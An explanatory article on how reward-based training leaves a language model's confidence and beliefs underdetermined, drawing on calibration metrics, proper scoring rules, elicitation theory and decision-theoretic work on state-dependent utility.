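# Why rewarding only actions leaves a model's internal beliefs underdetermined

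## What training rewards, and where a model's probability estimates can be read

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. During pre-training, developers train it to predict a huge body of existing text. During post-training, they reward it for responses people prefer, correct answers, or completed tasks. These post-training rewards depend on behaviour, and quite different probability estimates can produce the same behaviour. A model that gives an answer a 55% chance of being right and a model that gives it 99% may both write that answer and earn the same reward. The reward therefore leaves the estimate *underdetermined*, meaning that several values are compatible with the rewarded behaviour.

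Calibration matters whenever a person or a program must decide how much to rely on an answer. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) compares two models that are each right 90% of the time, but only one has confidence that tracks its correctness. Low confidence signals that model's likely errors, while the other model's errors look exactly like its correct answers.

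### Two kinds of training signal

Pre-training uses *log loss*. The model reads a stretch of real text and outputs its probabilities for the next token, and the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose that 70% of the texts with a certain beginning continue with "yes" and 30% with "no". A model that gives "yes" the probability $q$ pays, on average,

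$$-0.7\ln q - 0.3\ln(1-q),$$

which is smallest at $q = 0.7$. The average penalty is 0.61 there, 0.76 at $q = 0.9$ and 1.39 at $q = 0.99$. So log loss gives every number in the distribution a target. The target is a frequency in text, though, and where writers keep repeating a mistake, the best prediction repeats it too.

Log loss applies to tokens, but there is reason to expect it to calibrate the probabilities of whole answers too. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, consider a model that is 70% confident on a set of questions but right on only 60% of them. The loss would fall if the model lowered the probability of every wording of its favoured answer on just those questions. They prove that a model's confidence in its answers matches its accuracy if and only if no such adjustment can reduce the loss. It is an assumption that pre-training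 finds these adjustments, but a plausible one when the model can predict the distribution of its own answers before it starts writing. The argument depends on log loss or a related loss, and Nakkiran and colleagues see no reason to expect the same calibration from models trained by reinforcement.

Reinforcement learning works on samples. The model writes a response and a grader gives it a number. The algorithm then makes responses that scored above average more likely and the others less likely, as Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, describe for the widely used policy-gradient methods. The number may be an action-level reward, which grades what the model does or writes at a step, or an outcome-level reward, which grades only how the episode or answer turned out. Take the earlier question again, and let "yes" be the right answer in 70% of such cases. With a reward of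 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a model that writes "yes" with probability $q$ can expect

$$0.7q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.4q.$$

This is a straight line, highest at $q = 1$. It would also be highest there if "yes" were right in 51% or 99% of cases, so the model's output probability at the optimum is not enough to recover the 70%.

The reward also carries little information. According to *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026), when the reward is binary, $k$ sampled responses to a prompt provide at most $k$ bits of useful information. A written demonstration carries far more information, though much of it is irrelevant to the task. Developers also cannot simply reward the belief instead of the answer. As *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) explains, the beliefs in a network that nobody can interpret are hidden from the developer, so the training objective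 cannot depend on them directly. Developers can reward *true* answers and hope to get *honest* ones, meaning answers that report the model's own best guess.

Preference training relies on judgments of which response is better. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes how this works in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model writes several answers to one prompt, people rate them, and training gradually makes the higher-rated answers more likely. A second model usually learns to predict the ratings and helps with the grading. Direct preference optimization (DPO) doesn't use a second model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) presents it as the leading method in a family that trains the model directly on the preference data. Both RLHF and DPO train on comparisons of texts, so if raters prefer firm answers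 to hedged ones, training rewards firmness regardless of the model's underlying probability estimate.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) usually rewards only correctness. A program checks the final answer, for example against a reference solution in mathematics, and returns 1 or 0. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that a lucky guess then gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and admitting ignorance gets the same reward as a mistake. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* that because the reward depends only on correctness, nothing in the objective lowers the model's confidence in a wrong answer.

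### Four places to look for a probability

*On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) examines several ways to find out what probability a model assigns to a claim, such as that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*.

One way to read a model's probability estimate for a sentence is to follow the sentence with "True or False?" and look at the *token probability*, which is the probability the output layer assigns to "True". Asking the question a hundred times and counting the answers estimates much the same thing. But a token probability measures how likely a piece of text is, which can differ from how likely the text is to be correct. For example, a model may split its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris", which are the same answer. The token probability also depends on the *temperature*, a setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution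 before sampling. A model that gives "True" 75% at temperature 1 gives it 90% at temperature 0.5, with no change to the network. Keeling and Street allow that the temperature used in training may be a non-arbitrary choice. But they also object that these are probabilities of tokens, and that it is unclear how to derive the probability of a proposition from them.

Another place to read a model's probability estimate is its *stated confidence*, the number it writes when asked how sure it is. This number is sampled text, so a model that writes "75%" might have written "60%" or "90%" on another run. The number could also be accurate without reflecting the model's own state, if the model has learned to imitate what a well-calibrated person would write.

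A *probe* is a small classifier that takes only the network's internal activations, not its prompt or output, and learns to predict from them whether a statement is true. Herrmann and Levinstein compare it to inferring from a brain scan whether someone believes a claim. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about truth, but not that the network uses that information to generate text. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore say that a belief-like representation should be accurate and coherent, work uniformly across subjects, and play a part in producing the output.

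Finally, a model's probability estimates can be read from the *odds implied by its choices*. A bet that wins two points if an event happens and loses one if it does not is worth taking only when the event's probability is above one third, which is the bet's *decision threshold*. Whether the model accepts the bet therefore suggests whether its estimate is above or below that threshold. This inference depends on the payoffs governing the choice. Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that they do, because a model cannot collect its winnings and it is unclear whether it would care about money if it could.

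These readings come from different mechanisms and may not match. For example, *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that some models can often state their uncertainty accurately but then fail to act on it. Researchers also disagree about whether token probabilities or stated confidence are better calibrated, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) finds that the result can change with the method of comparison, even when the answers are the same.

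### Whether there is a belief to read

Reading a language model's beliefs presupposes that it has some. Sceptics hold that a model which only predicts sequences does not know anything. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this wrongly infers how a system works from what it was trained for. Evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness, yet humans track the truth in some domains because doing so helped them reproduce. Keeling and Street find it plausible that language models have degrees of confidence, but they judge the present evidence inconclusive and add that the usual measurements could be wrong even if such states exist. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) defends the modest view that one can ascribe mental states to a model without supposing that they are equivalent to human ones, much as people already do with animals.

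Questions about training can be answered with a less demanding notion of belief. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) treat a belief as a hidden number between 0 and 1 that predicts what a model will do. They gave each model 16 differently worded requests about each of 500 cases in three domains, including kidney-disease screening and the party game Werewolf. Some requests called for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. They then inferred one number per case from some of the responses and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions put the held-out responses in the right order about 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The predictions were much worse for weak models. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic can accept this result and still deny that it shows belief.

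Belief here means the probability that a model assigns to a statement or outcome, so far as one can say that it assigns one. Even when belief is defined through behaviour, training can leave it underdetermined, because training grades only a small part of what a model could do. Two models can agree on every graded answer and still respond differently to a bet that was not part of their training.

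### Calibration and scoring rules

A model is *calibrated* if its probabilities match frequencies: of the claims to which it gives 70%, 70% are true. Take ten answers, six of them right. The model puts 90% on five, of which four are right, and 60% on the other five, of which two are right. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) groups answers of similar confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size. The gaps here are 10 and 20 percentage points, so the ECE is 0.15. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between each probability and the outcome, coded 1 or 0, averaged over the answers:

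$$\frac{4(0.1)^2 + 1(0.9)^2 + 2(0.4)^2 + 3(0.6)^2}{10} = 0.225.$$

Lower is better for both measures.

With the same ten answers, cutting the two confidence levels to 80% and 40% makes the model perfectly calibrated. Giving every answer 60%, the overall success rate, also does this, but it doesn't distinguish the answers to trust from the rest. In *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023) separate calibration from discrimination, which is how well forecasts distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. They write the average score as miscalibration, minus discrimination, plus a term for the difficulty of the questions. For these ten answers, the difficulty term is 0.24 whatever the confidence levels.

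| Confidence in the ten answers | ECE | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on five, 60% on five | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.025 | 0.04 |
| 80% on five, 40% on five | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 60% on all ten | 0 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |

The uninformative forecast scores better than the overconfident one on ECE but worse on the Brier score. A low ECE alone is therefore weak evidence that a model's probabilities distinguish its good answers from its bad ones. ECE also depends on how one groups the forecasts.

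The Brier score is useful in training because it is a *strictly proper scoring rule*. A scoring rule is *proper* if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting their own probability, and *strictly* proper if no other report does as well. If an event has probability $p$ and a forecaster reports $q$, the expected Brier score is $(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$. The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when $q = p$. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by reporting dishonestly. Log loss is also strictly proper, which is why it could single out the 70% above.

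The error rate is a proper scoring rule but not a strictly proper one, because it depends only on whether each probability falls on the correct side of one half. The first and last forecasts in the table both have an error rate of four in ten, because every probability in them is above one half. The Brier score avoids this problem by averaging over all possible decision thresholds.

### Underdetermination and distortion

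Complaints that training spoils a model's confidence tend to merge the claim that the reward does not pull an estimate towards the truth (*underdetermination*) with the claim that training pushes the estimate away from it (*distortion*). Rewarding only correctness can cause both at once, in different estimates. It drives the token probability of the favoured answer towards 1, as the straight line above showed, but it has no direct effect on a confidence figure that the model writes and no one grades.

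If training does not grade a probability estimate, the estimate may stay where pre-training left it, and may even be accurate. Miscalibration after training therefore does not show whether training distorted the estimate or simply left it ungraded. A steady drift in one direction is some evidence of distortion, but it is not conclusive, because every update changes parameters that the ungraded estimate also depends on and can therefore shift it.

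Bereket and Leskovec generated 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, each with its own hidden rate of "yes", and trained a minimal model to output a probability between 0.01 and 0.99. The reward was the log score, so giving the correct probability earned the highest expected reward. Two standard algorithms recovered the hidden rates almost exactly, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.005 or less. A third, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), pushed predictions to 0.99 where the true rate was above one half and to 0.01 where it was below, for an ECE of 0.24. When the researchers counted any prediction above one half as a "yes", all three algorithms produced models that were right 75% of the time, so accuracy alone did not determine the probabilities.

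The distortion came from the step in GRPO that divides by the standard deviation. The algorithm samples several responses to the same prompt, subtracts their average reward from each reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the rewards. Once the predictions lean towards "yes", the rewards vary more when the answer is "no", so the division shrinks the penalties that would have corrected the lean. When Bereket and Leskovec removed the division and kept the same reward, the overconfidence disappeared.

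## How much a single best action reveals about a probability

Suppose that a model recommends, for each patient, whether to treat an illness or wait. Missing an illness costs 4, treating a healthy patient costs 1, and a correct recommendation costs nothing. If the patient is ill with probability $p$, treating costs $1-p$ on average and waiting costs $4p$. Treating is therefore better when

$$1-p < 4p, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > 0.2.$$

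So the decision threshold is 0.2. In general, if the loss from needless action is $a$ and the loss from a missed event is $b$, the threshold is $a/(a+b)$. Doubling both losses does not change the threshold.

The same formula works when even the right choice involves some loss. Levinstein's (2017) *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* gives the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella. If it rains, the loss is 1 with the umbrella and 4 without it. If it stays dry, the loss is 2 with the umbrella and 0 without it. Rain brings a loss of at least 1 either way, so subtracting that 1 doesn't change the decision. The loss from being caught in the rain is then 3 and the loss from carrying the umbrella needlessly is 2, so the threshold is 2/5.

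### Beliefs that earn the same reward

Suppose that 70% of the patients with certain symptoms are ill. An agent that believes the probability is 0.7 treats all of them, with an average loss of 0.3 per patient. Agents that believe it is 0.3 or 0.99 also treat everyone and earn the same reward, so training doesn't favor any of the three beliefs. An agent that believes it is 0.1 would wait, with an average loss of 2.8. The reward can therefore push a belief from below 0.2 to above it, but all beliefs above 0.2 earn the same reward.

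Adding cases with different penalties narrows the range. When both mistakes carry a penalty of 1, the threshold is 0.5. When the treatment is harsh and the illness mild, so that needless treatment carries a penalty of 4 and a missed illness a penalty of 1, the threshold is 0.8. The table gives each agent's choice and average penalty when the true rate is 0.7.

| Belief | Threshold 0.2 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 | Total cost |
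|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | wait, 2.8 | wait, 0.7 | wait, 0.7 | 4.2 |
| 0.3 | treat, 0.3 | wait, 0.7 | wait, 0.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.6 | treat, 0.3 | treat, 0.3 | wait, 0.7 | 1.3 |
| 0.7 | treat, 0.3 | treat, 0.3 | wait, 0.7 | 1.3 |
| 0.99 | treat, 0.3 | treat, 0.3 | treat, 1.2 | 1.8 |

The agents that believe 0.3 and 0.99 now do worse than the agent with the correct belief, but the agent that believes 0.6 does just as well, because any belief between 0.5 and 0.8 earns the best possible reward. Adding cases with a threshold of 0.9 would not narrow that range, because an agent that waits at 0.8 also waits at 0.9. A threshold of 0.65 would narrow it, because it falls inside the range. But Levinstein shows that with any finite set of thresholds, all beliefs between two neighbouring thresholds have the same expected loss, so even 99 evenly spaced thresholds leave intervals one percentage point wide.

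### Questions with many possible answers

A correctness-only reward gives even less information when a question has more than two possible answers. The expected reward for an answer is the probability it is right, so the best policy is to give the most likely one. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani et al., 2026) describes a patient with fever and pain in the lower right abdomen, who might have appendicitis or a kidney stone. If we add a bowel infection as a third possibility, a model with beliefs of (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) and one with beliefs of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) both answer "appendicitis". If appendicitis is the true cause in half of such cases, both earn 0.5 on average. But a clinician with the first set of beliefs would have good reason to order more tests, while one with the second might not.

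A model's choice of a single best answer shows only that it gave no other answer a higher probability. With three possible answers, the chosen one must have a probability of at least one third, but with a hundred, it could be barely above 1%. The choice also doesn't show how the model ranks the alternatives. Asking for the whole list of probabilities doesn't help if the grader checks only the top one. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call this the zero-one score, which is 1 if the outcome with the highest forecast probability occurs and 0 otherwise. Like the error rate, it is proper but not strictly proper.

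Elicitation theory is the study of which features of a probability distribution can be elicited by a loss function. In *Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties* (Frongillo and Kash, 2015), a loss *elicits* a feature if, for every distribution, reporting that feature gives a lower expected loss than any other report. Squared error elicits the mean. The 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, elicits the *mode*, the most probable outcome. (If several outcomes tie for most probable, any of them is a best answer.) A report's *level set* is the set of distributions for which it is optimal (*An Embedding Framework for the Design and Analysis of Consistent Polyhedral Surrogates*, 2022). Under 0–1 loss, the level set of "appendicitis" contains every distribution in which appendicitis is the most probable diagnosis. With three possible diagnoses, that is a third of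 all possible distributions, measured by area on the triangle that represents them.

Frongillo and Kash show that if a model reports only the probability of its most likely answer, no loss function that scores this number against the outcome can always make the honest report the best one. Suppose two forecasters have beliefs of (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) about the same three outcomes. Both should report 0.6. A loss function that makes 0.6 the best report for each of them also makes it the best report for a third forecaster whose beliefs are the average of theirs, because the third forecaster's expected loss for any report is the average of the other two's. But the third forecaster's beliefs are (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), so the honest report is 0.4.

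One way to learn a model's probability for its answer is to ask for both together. The answer is either right or wrong, so a strictly proper scoring rule can grade the stated probability. Damani and colleagues built a training reward on this idea.

Frongillo and Kash point out that for continuous quantities, no loss elicits the mode across a rich enough range of distributions. A grader that accepts any answer within a fixed distance of the true value, say 5 units, instead elicits the midpoint of the 10-unit interval most likely to contain that value. The best answer again reveals where that interval is, but not how likely it is to contain the true value.

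### Averaging over all stakes

A reward on actions can identify a probability exactly if it covers every possible threshold. For any number $c$ between 0 and 1, suppose the penalty is $c$ for acting when the event does not happen and $1-c$ for failing to act when it does. By the formula above, the threshold is $c/(c+1-c) = c$. An agent that assigns the event probability $q$ acts whenever $c$ is below $q$ and never when $c$ is above it.

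If the event fails to happen, the agent pays $c$ at every threshold below $q$. If it does happen, the agent pays $1-c$ at every threshold above $q$. Twice the sum of these losses over all thresholds is

$$2\int_0^q c\,dc = q^2 \quad\text{if the event fails,}\qquad 2\int_q^1 (1-c)\,dc = (1-q)^2 \quad\text{if it happens.}$$

The Brier score grades a stated probability, and it is also a reward on actions averaged over all stakes. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) works through this calculation for weather forecasts.

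Levinstein describes a bet in which a ticket pays $2 if an event happens and nothing otherwise, and the seller picks its price at random between $0 and $2. An agent with belief 0.7 buys at any price below $1.40. If the event doesn't happen, the agent loses whatever it paid. If the event happens and the agent did not buy, it has missed a profit. Averaged over all prices, the loss is 0.49 if the event doesn't happen and 0.09 if it does, which are the Brier scores for a forecast of 0.7.

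The calculation also shows how much reward a wrong belief loses. When the true probability is $p$, an agent with belief $q$ makes the wrong choice only at thresholds between $p$ and $q$. At such a threshold $c$, the wrong choice earns $|c-p|$ less on average than the right one. Twice the sum of these losses is $(q-p)^2$. With a true rate of 0.7, the belief 0.3 therefore earns 0.16 less than the correct belief and 0.99 earns about 0.084 less, so the reward now distinguishes the three agents. The correct belief is the only one that maximizes the average reward, but beliefs close to it earn almost as much. A belief of 0.71 earns only 0.0001 less, because it leads to wrong choices at very few thresholds, and at those thresholds the two actions are almost equally good.

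Savage's 1971 characterization of proper scoring rules explains the same difference geometrically, through the shape of the lowest achievable expected cost as a function of the true probability $p$. In the treatment example, this cost is the smaller of $4p$ and $1-p$, so its graph is two straight segments that meet at $p = 0.2$. The same action is best for every probability along a segment. For the Brier score, the lowest expected cost is $p(1-p)$, which curves everywhere, so every probability has its own best report. Gneiting and Raftery prove a general version of this result for rewards, where the curve bends the other way. Leaving aside irregular cases, a scoring rule is strictly proper exactly when the best expected reward is a strictly convex function of the probability, which has no straight stretches.

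The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, but Schervish showed in *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989) that any non-negative weighting of the threshold losses gives a proper scoring rule. The paper also shows that, under mild conditions, every proper scoring rule for yes-or-no events comes from such a weighting. The rule is strictly proper if every interval of thresholds, however short, gets some weight. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) loosely compares building scoring rules from threshold losses to Fourier analysis, which builds complicated signals out of simple waves.

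Log loss, the pre-training loss, comes from the weights $1/(c(1-c))$. If the event happens, an agent with belief $q$ pays

$$\int_q^1 \frac{1-c}{c(1-c)}\,dc = -\ln q.$$

These weights grow without limit near 0 and 1, so log loss penalizes mistakes about near-certainties much more than the Brier score does. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) checks the relationship numerically. In one simulated betting game, a simple average of the forecasts fell 0.0891 bits per round short of an ideal forecaster under the log score. Using these weights to add up the extra loss from its decisions at every threshold gave the same number.

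The choice of weights can change which forecaster scores better. In Dimitriadis and colleagues' comparison of day-ahead solar flare forecasts, the Korean Space Weather Agency had a better Brier score than Trinity College Dublin (0.184 against 0.193), and their error rates were nearly equal. But the Korean log score was infinite, which can only happen if a forecaster gives zero probability to something that then happens. Which score to prefer depends on which decisions matter. In Levinstein's example, whether the probability of a house fire is 1% or 0.01% matters a great deal for buying insurance, but hardly any decision depends on whether it is one in a million or one in ten million. For AI agents that forecast whether they will finish a task, the relevant decisions include when to hand the work to a person. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) notes that designers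 can shift weight towards the thresholds they care about without rewarding dishonest reports, as long as all thresholds keep some weight.

### Knowing the payoffs, and acting well without a probability

These derivations assume an agent that knows the payoffs and chooses the action that minimizes its expected cost. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) states the same condition for medical classifiers, where the link between scoring rules and decisions holds if the thresholds are optimal for the costs. If a model has learned the wrong costs, or optimizes for something other than the stated costs, its choice to treat no longer implies a belief above 0.2.

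Levinstein also assumes that neither the action nor the belief affects whether the event happens, and that the agent places no value on holding a particular belief. For example, taking an umbrella doesn't make it rain, and treating a patient doesn't change whether the patient was already ill. But treatment may well change whether the patient recovers, so one would have to ask for separate probabilities of recovery with and without treatment.

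Even when the rewards are clear, an agent can choose well without computing a probability. Suppose that 70% of patients with a fever are ill and 5% of those without one are. If treatment is the better choice whenever the probability of illness is above 0.2, the rule "treat if there is a fever" is optimal. Reinforcement learning can find this rule by trial and error, because treating feverish patients earns more reward on average than waiting. The agent never has to calculate 0.7 or compare it with 0.2. The same is true if the stakes vary, so that the threshold is sometimes 0.5 or 0.8. The agent can still choose optimally every time by using a table with six entries, one for each combination of patient type and threshold.

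The table fails when the stakes change and the threshold moves to a value it doesn't list, such as 0.75. An agent that believes the probability is 0.7 and understands the new stakes will wait, but the table's entries for 0.5 and 0.8 give different actions for a patient with a fever. To choose well at every threshold, a model must switch from treating to waiting at exactly 0.7. Such a model has a belief of 0.7 in Smolin and Wilder's sense, a hidden number that predicts what it will do, even if no part of the network stores that number.

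## How a different belief and a different preference produce the same choices

A model that treats a patient at every decision threshold below 0.7 and waits at every threshold above it seems to believe that the patient has a 70% chance of being ill. This assumes that a given cost matters as much to the model when the patient is ill as when the patient is healthy. A model that believes the chance is only 40% will make the same choices if it cares 3.5 times as much about costs that arise when the patient is ill.

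Utility is a number for how much an agent values an outcome, and a state is one way an uncertain matter could turn out. Economists call utility *state-dependent* if the same prize is worth more to the agent in one state than in another. Choices then reflect probability multiplied by value, and many different pairs of probability and value have the same product.

### What bets assume

Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage developed the idea of inferring a person's beliefs from their bets. Savage proved in 1954 that anyone whose choices satisfy certain axioms acts as if maximizing expected utility, with a single probability for each event. But Baccelli (2019) explains in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* that this probability is unique only if we assume each prize has the same utility in every state, and that no choice can confirm this assumption. Ramsey's method starts from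 an "ethically neutral" event, one the person doesn't care about either way. Baccelli objects that starting there assumes the problem is already solved.

The game theorist Robert Aumann raised the difficulty with Savage in a letter that appeared in print as *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (1987). In the standard example, Mr. Smith's wife faces an operation that will either cure or kill her, and he bets money on the result. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, works through several ways that her death might change how he values money. Suppose he thinks both results equally likely:

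- If he would become more cautious with money, the event he seems to think more likely can change with the stakes. This violates one of Savage's axioms, so an observer can tell that something is wrong.
- If every dollar would be worth half as much to him, his bets satisfy all the axioms, and the observer wrongly concludes that he gives the operation a two-thirds chance of success.
- If money would mean nothing to him, his bets again satisfy all the axioms, and he appears certain that she will survive.

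In *Belief identification by proxy*, Tsakas (2025) quotes Savage's reply to Aumann. Savage agreed that "the problem is serious" but was willing to live with it until something better came along.

### Changing beliefs and values together

The post *Utility functions and probabilities are entangled* describes two donors who both start funding AI alignment research. April now thinks the research has a 10% chance of working, and that success would be as good as saving 10 billion lives. Autumn thinks it has a 0.001% chance, but that success would be as good as saving 100 trillion lives. Both expect the research to do as much good as saving a billion lives, so their donations don't show which of them changed her beliefs and which changed her values.

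The same thing can be done for every choice at once. Let $p(s)$ be the probability of state $s$ and $u(a,s)$ the utility of act $a$ in that state. Pick any other probabilities $p'(s)$ that are positive for the same states, and set

$$u'(a,s) = u(a,s)\,\frac{p(s)}{p'(s)}.$$

The new probabilities cancel, so every act keeps its expected utility:

$$\sum_s p'(s)\,u'(a,s) = \sum_s p(s)\,u(a,s).$$

Suppose a bet is worth $+1$ if an event happens and $-2$ if it does not. An agent that gives the event a probability of 0.8 has an expected utility of $0.8 - 0.4 = 0.4$. A second agent gives the event a probability of $p' = 0.4$, but its utilities for the bet are $1 \times 0.8/0.4 = 2$ and $-2 \times 0.2/0.6 = -2/3$, so its expected utility is also $0.8 - 0.4 = 0.4$. A safe option worth 0.3 to the first agent in both states is worth 0.6 and 0.1 to the second, which gives the same expected utility of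 0.3. With utilities rescaled this way, the two agents assign the same expected utility to every option and so make the same choices.

Baccelli (2019) uses a currency example, adapted from Schervish and others, to show that neither description is obviously right. Suppose a euro will be worth one dollar if an event happens and two dollars if it doesn't. Someone who is indifferent between winning $10 if the event happens and winning $10 if it doesn't seems to give the event a probability of 1/2. But if we measure the same bets in euros and assume that a euro has the same value in both states, the probability comes out as 1/3.

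Only the relative size of the stakes matters here. Tsakas notes that adding a fixed amount of utility to every outcome in one state does not change the inferred belief. A voter who badly wants a candidate to win can still accurately reveal their belief through bets, as long as an extra dollar is worth the same to them whoever wins.

Strictly proper scoring rules have the same problem. Tsakas shows that under a quadratic rule such as the Brier score, the agent does best by reporting its true odds multiplied by the relative value of the reward in the two states. In the example above, the second agent values rewards six times as much if the event happens. It believes the probability is 0.4, or odds of 2 to 3, so it reports odds of 4 to 1, or a probability of 0.8. The difference doesn't matter for predicting the agent's choices, but it could badly mislead someone who uses the reported probability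 in a decision of their own.

### Whether evidence separates the two agents

One might expect new evidence to expose the difference, but it doesn't if both agents agree on how likely the evidence is in each state. Call this likelihood $L(s)$. Bayes' rule multiplies each probability by $L(s)$, and the ratio in $u'$ still cancels:

$$\sum_s p'(s)\,L(s)\,u'(a,s) = \sum_s p(s)\,L(s)\,u(a,s).$$

Each agent then divides by the overall probability it gave to the evidence. This number differs between the agents but is the same for all acts, so both still rank the acts in the same order. Suppose the evidence is twice as likely if the event happens as if it doesn't. The first agent's belief rises from 0.8 to 0.89 and the second's from 0.4 to 0.57. The first now values the bet at 0.67 and the safe option at 0.3. The second values them at 0.86 and 0.39, which are both 9/7 times the first agent's values.

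A comment on *Utility functions and probabilities are entangled* argues that evidence distinguishes between combinations of belief and preference that initially produce the same choices. It compares a startup founder who sees a 10% chance of making $9 billion with one who sees a 90% chance of making $1 billion, so both expect $0.9 billion. Evidence that favours success by 2 to 1 raises the chances to 18% and 95%, and the expected profits to $1.64 billion and $0.95 billion. To match the first founder, the second would need to believe in a 164% chance of success.

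But the comment rescales only the startup's profit. Suppose both founders could instead accept $1.2 billion to give up the startup. The first accepts before the evidence arrives and refuses afterwards. For the second, the full transformation also divides the value of the offer by 9 if the startup would succeed and multiplies it by 9 if it would fail. After the evidence, the offer is worth 0.69 on the second founder's scale, less than the startup's 0.95, so the second founder refuses it as well. The comment is right about someone who values money in the ordinary way, but assuming that the second founder does is an extra assumption about values.

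Telling both agents the odds can make their choices differ. Suppose both accept that the event in the earlier bet has a 30% chance. The first agent now values the bet at $0.3 - 1.4 = -1.1$ and declines it. The second values it at $0.6 - 0.47 = 0.13$ and accepts. This is consistent with the result about evidence, because two agents who start from different beliefs and agree on the likelihoods can't both reach 30% by updating on the same evidence. The test works only if each agent gives up its own estimate and adopts the announced one.

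### Proposed ways out

Edi Karni and David Schmeidler use stated probabilities to measure values directly. They would ask Mr. Smith to compare outcomes such as "$100 and the operation has succeeded" and "$0 and the operation has failed", and lotteries over such outcomes. Because the lotteries' probabilities are given, his answers show how much he values money in each state. Dividing those values out of his ordinary preferences then leaves his beliefs. Peter Fishburn had earlier used a related method, in which a person compares one act given that an event happens with another act given that it does not.

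Nobody can actually make these choices, because they would require choosing whether Mrs. Smith lives or dies. Baccelli concludes that if people cannot influence an event, their choices alone can't fully reveal their beliefs about it, and we must also know preferences that go beyond choices. This argument is conclusive for the transformation above, which is constructed so that the two agents make the same ordinary choices. For cases like the cautious husband, Baccelli says only that a solution based on choices seems unlikely. A language model can easily answer hypothetical questions, but its answers are more text and may not reflect the values that govern its actions. Some tests compare stated beliefs with choices without assuming any particular utility.

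Jacques Drèze proposed studying agents who can influence the event they are betting on, such as an archer betting on hitting a target. If different acts lead to different probabilities, a single set of multipliers usually can't preserve the expected utility of all of them. This approach might help identify an AI agent's beliefs about whether it will finish a task, but not its beliefs about facts it can't change. It also requires assumptions about how much exerting the influence reduces the agent's utility.

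Tsakas adds a second uncertain event, called a *proxy*. In his example, a man is paralyzed, and his wife is indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he does not recover. If money is worth the same to her either way, she must believe he has a 90% chance of recovery. Suppose he is also in a drug trial, where he has a 50% chance of receiving the drug and otherwise receives a placebo. For a given health outcome, she doesn't care which he received, so ordinary bets can reveal her beliefs about which it was.

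Say she thinks there is an 80% chance that he received the drug if he recovers, and a 40% chance if he doesn't. If $x$ is her overall probability of recovery, then

$$0.8x + 0.4(1-x) = 0.5,$$

so $x = 0.25$. The chance that he recovers and received the placebo is then $0.25 \times 0.2 = 0.05$, and dividing by the 50% chance of a placebo gives 0.10. If she thinks a placebo changes nothing, 10% is also her belief about his recovery without the trial. She must therefore value money 81 times as much if he recovers.

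This method replaces one assumption about values with several that may be easier to defend. Tsakas compares it to instrumental variables in statistics, where researchers look for a variable that makes their assumptions plausible. But no one can confirm from the wife's choices that she is indifferent between drug and placebo, that she thinks the placebo has no effect, or that she accepts the stated 50% chance of receiving the drug. If she privately thought that chance was 60%, the same answers would imply a 25% chance of recovery without the drug, not 10%. A language model that doubted the experimenter's figures would cause the same error.

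Mononen shows in *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity* that beliefs can often be identified if the agent doesn't maximize expected utility with a single probability. For example, a cautious agent might consider every probability of an event from 0.3 to 0.7 and judge each option by the worst case. It uses 0.3 for options that are better for it when the event happens and 0.7 for options that are better when it doesn't. Its willingness to trade a gain in one state for a gain in the other therefore changes abruptly where the two outcomes have equal utility. That point reveals how much the agent values money in each state.

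If an agent maximizes expected utility with a single probability, its choices don't identify that probability. Mononen calls this a "knife-edge case", but it is the relevant one if we want to know whether a model's probability is 0.4 or 0.8. Baccelli adds that for cautious agents, the set of probabilities inferred from their choices may partly reflect their dislike of uncertainty rather than their beliefs. Identification also fails if utilities can depend on both the state and the chosen act.

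### When the agent may also be irrational

All of this assumes that the agent chooses well given its beliefs and values. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It divides an agent into a reward function, which describes what the agent wants, and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the agent's biases. The paper includes false beliefs among the human limitations the planner must account for.

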